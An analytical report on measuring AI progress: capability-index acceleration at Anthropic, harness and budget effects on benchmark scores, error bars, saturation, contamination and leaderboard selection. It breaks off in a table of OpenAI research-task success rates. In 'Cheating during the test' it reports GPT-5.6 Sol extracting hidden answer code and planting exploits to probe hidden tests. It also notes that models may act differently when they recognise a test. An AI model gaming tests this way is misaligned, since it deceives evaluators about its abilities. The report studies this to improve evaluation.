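Estimates from Anthropic's own index had already varied widely depending on where the break was placed. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Claude Mythos Preview, reports two estimates from the company. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of improvement rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate had only about two months of data after the break, so one unusually strong model could change it greatly.

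METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, with access to training records, spending on computing power and scores for unreleased models. It also held about 15 interviews with staff. In its assessment, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems).

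METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval for the index trend, which covers only statistical uncertainty, because it also allows for doubts about what the index measures.

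Including unreleased models changed Anthropic's estimate, which was about 1.7 without these newest results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models make this explanation untenable.

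The size of the speedup also depends on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, cites METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, 1.9 times that is about 29 points, which would be only about 1.5 times a more typical rate of, say, 20 points. METR also cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

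The unit problem applies here too. Anthropic's models covered one range of the scale before October 2025 and a higher range afterwards, so the figure of 1.9 assumes that a point represents the same gain in both ranges. The true acceleration was smaller if points at the top of the scale represent smaller gains than points lower down, and greater if they represent larger gains.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If the contributions simply add up, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly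 because faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it is hard to know exactly how much.

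The redactions don't seem to have been tied to a favourable result. METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free use of their models. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

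The assessment is consistent with Epoch's public index showing no break in 2026. That index follows released models from every developer, so its leading score could rise steadily while one company sped up, especially if that company started behind or held back its best models. METR's findings are good evidence that Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks have been rising faster, but much weaker evidence for the exact figure of 1.9 or for a similar acceleration across the industry.

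## How much does a score depend on how the test is run?

Two testers can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark because they ran the test under different conditions or because of chance. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but not the effect of different conditions. A capability index is calculated as if each score depended only on the model.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that OpenAI had changed several scores after publishing it in September 2026. The score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Those percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41 problems (the full set has 43), so a difference of four problems would account for the drop of almost ten points.

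OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. This explanation combines differences in test conditions with chance variation between runs. In one case the conditions were clearly the cause, as GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% with a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

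### Prompts, tools and task versions

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 have Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores published by their developers and by the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The developers' figures below come from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), and the rest come from the leaderboard.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported scores | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| Leaderboard, each developer's own agent software | 83.4% | 83.1% |
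| Anthropic's reported scores, mini-SWE-agent harness | About 81% | 84.3% |
| Leaderboard, Terminus 2 harness | 78.2% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5's scores span almost ten points. It leads in the first two rows and trails in the last two, so each company's figures put its own model ahead.

Scores also depend on the version of the tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code by 12.1%.

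Even a multiple-choice exam, which needs very little software, can give different results with different prompts. Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond differed from the developer's by ten points. Epoch found it hard to trace the exact cause because testers often don't report their prompt or their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and warn that on saturated benchmarks, changing the prompt can shift a score by as much as the gap between the leading models.

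### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Memory handling made the largest difference on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI examined the official harness and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

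OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its unpublished semi-private games using both of its harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are the two settings above.

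| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

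Changing the reasoning effort shifted scores by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes its reasoning in visible text, which this harness can keep. But ARC Prize ran each combination only once, so chance may also have contributed.

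Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. ARC Prize originally excluded custom harnesses because they can contain their designers' insights into the task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a known game.

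That objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which uses general memory features that any developer can switch on. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. A harness that discards this reasoning treats all models alike but handicaps those trained to rely on it.

TNW's headline goes too far in crediting the harness rather than the model. With the same kind of memory settings, Sol reached only 38.3%. Sol and Astra played different games, but under the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which suggests that the choice of games can't explain a gap of about 60 points.

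A more elaborate harness may close such a gap. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially. ARC Prize restricts access to its semi-private games, so the company presumably used the public ones, which it could adjust its harness to fit.

ARC Prize now labels Standard and Provider Adapter scores separately. The Standard scores are better evidence of how much Astra improved on Sol, while the Provider Adapter scores are more relevant to a developer who plans to use OpenAI's memory features.

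### Attempts and budgets on FrontierMath Erdős

A model may also solve more problems because the tester spends more money. Adamczewski and Bloom tested this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, less systematically than they ran the main benchmark, but their results are unusually detailed. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

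In the official run, each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or different agent settings, brought its total to five:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
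| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the first two problems every time, always for less than $300. Every solution to the other three cost more than that. The larger budget therefore seems to be the main reason Astra solved five problems instead of the two it solved in the official run, although luck evidently mattered on the last three. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

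The official score is still 3%, because the other models didn't get the extra attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a release of proofs by OpenAI. That total isn't a score for any model, since the solvers didn't all have the same budget.

Even a fixed budget can be enforced incorrectly. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the harness calculated its costs using Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and removed one solution, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. They acknowledge that Astra might have behaved differently if its budget display had been correct.

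Writing the answer in the required form also uses up some of the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument and still score zero because it ran out of money while formalising it.

### Why scores should be plotted against cost

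Testing has become expensive because tasks are longer and models work on them for longer. One run of GPQA Diamond needs only 198 replies. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5's run used 8 billion tokens and cost about $4,700, or $71 for each of the 66 tasks. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, and together they cost about $358,500 at retail prices.

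High costs also make it harder to measure how much chance affects a score. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run.

A model's score can change with how much testers let it spend on each task. One model might lead at $1 per task and trail at $100 because it finds easy solutions quickly but gains little from a larger budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against cost per task, with a line connecting each model's results at different reasoning levels.

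Such a chart also shows progress that isn't visible in a list of top scores. Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 at about 1/400 of the price. Price is an imperfect measure of effort because a company can change it without changing the model, so it helps to report the number of tokens too.

### How much scores vary by chance

Suppose two models take the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 under identical conditions, and one scores 66.4% and the other 57.9%. If a model attempts n independent tasks once each and solves a share p of them, the standard error is:

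SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This is the typical distance between the measured score and the model's average over an endless supply of similar tasks. For the first model it is √(0.664 × 0.336 / 66), or 5.8 points, and for the second it is 6.1 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is:

SE of the difference = √(5.8² + 6.1²) = 8.4 points

The lead of 8.5 points is therefore about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much nearly a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from an 8-point deficit for the first model to a 25-point lead.

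Gaps at the top of the table are often smaller. In Artificial Analysis's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The gap between first and third is 3.1 points, or about two tasks.

### Repeated runs and task-by-task comparison

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts. If a model attempts each of n tasks K times, then:

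SE² = (V + W / K) / n

V is the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, which is large if the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Repeating each task reduces only the error that comes from W. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Four attempts per task then reduce the standard error by 29% compared with one attempt, and unlimited attempts would reduce it by only 42%.

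Repeats can help much less than that. GPT-5.5 attempted each task in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench five times. Of the first 20 tasks alphabetically, it solved 16 every time, two some of the time, and two never. With results like these, running each task five times instead of once reduces the standard error by only about 7%.

Comparing the models task by task is often more effective, and it needs no extra runs. Suppose that model A solves 44 of the 66 tasks and model B solves 38. Both solve 35, A alone solves 9, B alone solves 3, and neither solves the other 19. The 54 tasks on which they agree say nothing about which is better. A's lead comes from the other 12, where it wins 9 to 3:

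SE of the difference = √(9 + 3 − (9 − 3)² / 66) / 66 = 5.1 points

Treating the same scores as independent gives a standard error of 8.4 points. The paired method gives a smaller one because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Even with the paired method, A's lead of 9.1 points is less than two standard errors.

Neither method makes up for a shortage of tasks. If two models' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, Miller's formulas imply that 66 tasks with three attempts each give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 15 points at the 5% significance level. With unlimited attempts, the detectable difference is still about 10 points, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 730 tasks. Miller gives 969 tasks because he uses 1/9 for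 the variance of the paired difference, although his assumptions imply 1/12.

Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled once he accounted for this grouping. AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks come from only four simulated projects, so a model that happens to suit one project could score higher on many tasks.

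Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between attempts, but Miller advises against it. A model may then always get a true-or-false question right if it previously had a 60% chance of doing so, and always get it wrong if it had a 40% chance. This increases the differences between questions, and the model no longer behaves as it would for users.

Running the tests enough times can measure a model's accuracy on these 66 tasks to any precision, but measuring its accuracy on similar tasks in general takes more tasks. If a harness discards information the model needs, more runs will measure the lowered score more precisely but won't correct it.

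### What a score report must state

To compare two scores, a reader needs the following for each:

- the benchmark's version, the number of tasks and any tasks left out
- the exact version of the model and its reasoning effort
- the prompt, harness, tools and memory handling
- the number of attempts per task, how the tester combined them, and the limits on time, tokens and money
- the grader, including its version if it is a language model
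- the cost and number of tokens per task
- the standard error, what it covers, and the results for each task, so that others can make a paired comparison

A "±" needs an explanation of what it measures. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard lists Opus 5.5 at 64.8% ±3.1, while the standard error formula for single attempts at 66 tasks gives ±5.9. The smaller figure may mostly reflect variation between runs, in which case it would understate the uncertainty about how the model would score on similar tasks.

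Testers should also say if they picked the best of several results. OpenAI did this in its launch post for Astra, with the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". If six effort levels were really equally good and each score had an independent chance error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was the best of six runs with the Provider Adapter, although the other five were also above 96%.

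Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the technical document for Astra also didn't give the number of items in OpenAI's hallucination test. Astra's rate on that test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in successive versions of the launch post. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, considers late changes normal because developers are still settling the model and the test setup in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to say what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

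## Why do benchmarks stop being informative?

Even a carefully run test can stop giving useful information. The best models may all score about the same (saturation), the questions may have entered their training data (contamination), developers may have tuned their models to the test, or a model may cheat while taking it. One benchmark can have all four problems, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, keeping the questions secret doesn't help if they are too easy.

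### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each, such as age, size and who wrote the questions. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the ceiling and too close to separate statistically. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated instead, because a new kind of model might spread them out again.

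Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is tiny compared with SE. The study labels saturation "high" when the index is 0.7 or higher, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

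On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With the study's standard error of 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam, where the top five were 11.4 points apart, has an index of 0.22. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its makers regularly update its questions. The best models scored only about 79% on it, so scores appear to have stagnated.

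Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so MATH-500 counts as having about 22 questions. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index about 0.14, which they label "low". When they used the full number of questions for each test, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

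Saturation was common even among new benchmarks, affecting 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant by itself, but when the researchers considered all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, which gives larger tests a smaller standard error.

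Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age, while keeping the test data private made no detectable difference. Both findings are tentative, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which makes a fair comparison difficult, and only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The study cites ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation, but its first version has since saturated. The result for private tests still makes sense, because hiding a question keeps models from memorising the answer but doesn't make the question harder for a model that has really improved.

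Saturation can also be good news. If a test is valid and the top models all score near its ceiling, they have probably learned the task, and evaluators can move on to a harder one.

### Detecting contamination with new questions

The most direct way to detect contamination is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

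A drop in scores would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the researchers checked whether they were. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

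Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 did 6% worse on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it, so contamination seems to have exaggerated a real ability. Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K.

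A model whose score doesn't drop on new problems may still have seen the old test. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the strongest models saw the test but had learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems anyway. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral probably didn't clean the training data for just one model.

A cheaper method is to test a model on questions published after its training data ends. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes an experiment in which GPT-4's performance showed a "cliff like decline" on medium and hard problems from newer competitions. But the newer problems may simply have been harder. New problems can also resemble old ones. Researchers found that similar versions of several problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics contest were online before the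 contest took place. Questions published after one model's cut-off may also be in the next model's training data.

### Completing half-shown questions

Another test shows a model the first part of a question and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites earlier research in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them word for word. It completed almost no problems published after its training.

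Anand tried the method on seven small open models to find out how often it gives the wrong result. False alarms are common when little text is left to complete. With 80% of each problem showing, the models exactly completed 6.2% of the AIME 2026 problems on average, even though the contest was held after all seven were released. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to guess. With 60% or less showing, the models completed none exactly.

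The method can also miss contamination. Two of the seven models were made by further training Qwen2.5-Math models, which earlier tests had strongly suggested were contaminated. Yet these two completed hardly any problems that unrelated models couldn't. They may have lost the ability to recite the questions while keeping the benefit of having seen them. Anand doesn't claim to have proved this, but recommends treating a negative result as only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

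Other methods check whether a model assigns unusually high probabilities to the test's text. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers deliberately trained small models on a mathematics test. A single copy in the pretraining data pushed their loss on the test below what should have been the minimum. But these models had at most 344 million parameters, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which such signals were weak for modern models. Contamination is hardest for outsiders to detect in closed models, because their developers don't disclose the training data.

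### Recent models that recite tests

Some newer open models can recite benchmark questions along with their answers. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a leak only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. After one programming problem from HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order and reproduced the misspelling "examble".

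| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | GSM8K problems recited | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when the recited questions count as wrong. This adjustment is too harsh as an estimate of its ability, because it assumes that ERNIE couldn't have solved any of those questions without having memorized them. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. It didn't recite 19.9% of the problems, and it solved about 86% of those (17.2 / 19.9), compared with about 92% of the recited ones. If the unrecited problems were new to the model, leakage added only about five points to its score. But ERNIE may have trained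 on those problems too without being able to recite them. Testing it on new problems, like those in GSM1k, would show the effect of leakage more clearly.

Most of the 20 benchmarks are old, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also has evidence about Terminal-Bench 4.0, which evaluators still use to compare leading models. An earlier audit found that Kimi K3.1 sometimes stated rules that appear only in the benchmark's hidden tests. The model kept following one such rule even after the auditors changed a task file to contradict it. The paper repeated part of this audit with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the highest Terminal-Bench 4.0 score in Artificial Analysis's results. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3.

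In one task, which asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. A model could know these ranges from music textbooks, so this match is weak evidence of exposure to the tests. An automatic judge counted the matches, and some of the others may also be informed guesses. It is much harder to explain without exposure to the tests why a model would follow an old rule that contradicts the current instructions.

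There is less evidence about leading closed models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tried to guess the exact wording of a missing wrong option in multiple-choice questions. All three succeeded far more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This suggests some memorisation, but some guesses on the new questions were also correct, so the researchers suspect that models can sometimes guess an option from a pattern in the others.

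### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Developers can also raise a score without leaked questions. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Chatbot Arena, a public website, became such a target. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo-like ratings.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and made only the best one public. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

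Picking the highest of several scores favours lucky ones. The researchers demonstrated this by entering one model twice under different names. The two entries were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If 27 identical entries had margins of that size, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of comparisons, but that lead can move it up several places in a crowded ranking.

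LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from testing versions privately at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. It also says that any developer could test this way and that LMArena's rules had been public since March 2024. If a developer tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena plans to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

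The operators also rejected a simulation in the paper, in which private testing added as much as 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. This objection is fair, and the paper also gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another.

New votes will correct a lucky score, but they won't undo a choice based on what the site's visitors happen to like. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions were rated 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. LMArena thinks it is good for its site to help a developer find the best version. That is reasonable if the voters' preferences match those of the model's users, but a version could win votes through its style without being more capable.

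Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, complained that in its first public replies the site ignored the paper's point about picking the best score. He argues that hiding the other scores also deprives outsiders of useful information about how well a company builds models. Cohere, which led the paper, had its own reasons to complain, since it competes on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared in relatively few comparisons.

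### Training on similar tasks

Developers that enter more models in Chatbot Arena also collect more of its visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues tested the effect by raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model grader, so the same gain might not appear in human votes.

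MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and changes their requirements or starting code. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared the two sets, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that developers have fitted their models to particular benchmarks. Some of the drop may instead be because the changes made the tasks harder. To rule this out for GSM1k, its creators had people try both its problems and the original ones.

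The line between legitimate practice and training on the test is hard to draw. Training a model on thousands of programming tasks may well make it better at programming, even if the tasks resemble a benchmark's. But *Beyond the Black Box* cites experiments in which training on altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data of the same kind. Removing only exact copies from the training data is therefore not enough to keep a test fair.

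### Cheating during the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put exploits in trial submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

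The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. If the cheating runs were counted as successes, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would be nearly seven working weeks. The lowest and highest estimates are more than four doublings apart, which is well over a year of progress at the rate METR reported in November.

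Each way of scoring the runs in which a model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly, while any cheating that METR missed can lead to an overestimate. Counting them as successes rewards the model for finding loopholes, which is a different skill from doing the work. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval then extends beyond five years of full-time work.

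METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. METR also believes that a test's prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so two evaluators could get different time horizons for the same model because one forbids shortcuts more clearly.

METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and if this changes their behaviour, their scores become a less reliable guide to what they do elsewhere.

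### What the remedies cost

Evaluators can look for cheating by reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. This is slow when a test has hundreds of long runs. A language model can do much of the reading, but evaluators have to check its judgments. Outsiders also often lack access to the most useful material. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, but under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. It also warns that a future model that shows much less bad behaviour may only have learned to hide that behaviour better.

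Replacing the questions regularly helps limit contamination. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, recommends tests with new questions every month and tests that generate their tasks at the moment of use, run by organisations outside the leading AI companies. However, writing good questions takes a lot of work. Even for the school arithmetic in GSM1k, only 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained after its makers checked them and matched them to the old test. Scores may also be hard to compare if the difficulty varies from month to month.

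Test makers can adjust for changes in difficulty by comparing the scores of models run on both the old and new versions, much as Epoch's capability index links different benchmarks. They have to pay to rerun older models, and can do so only if the developers still offer them. If leaked answers have raised those models' scores on the old version, the new one will look harder than it is, and the adjusted scores will overstate how capable later models are.

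Private questions are the strongest protection against contamination, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The audits of SWE-bench were possible because anyone could read the tasks. Readers have to trust the makers of a private test about whether the answer key is right, whether the tasks are fair and which companies have seen them. Publishing full transcripts would make the results easier to check but would also reveal the questions.

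A private test of a closed model isn't completely private, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought companies typically don't train on such data, but kept some unused problems in reserve in case GSM1k leaked this way. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. Delayed publication lets outsiders eventually check the questions, though by then most buyers will be comparing newer models on other tests.

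## Do gains on benchmarks carry over to real work?

A model whose score rises on a sound benchmark has become better at the benchmark's tasks, but its users may not get more done. To check, researchers record how often AI agents succeed at work as it comes up, run controlled trials, count what programmers and firms produce, or give an agent one long, open-ended job. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) accept in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that rising scores show some progress towards automating AI research, but find it unclear how directly this translates into productivity. The evidence so far, nearly all of it from programming and AI research, suggests that there are gains in real work, but that they are smaller and more uneven than the scores imply.

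### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from 18 November 2026, estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks the company's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

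The rate also depended heavily on the type of work. Two of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Type of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
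| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

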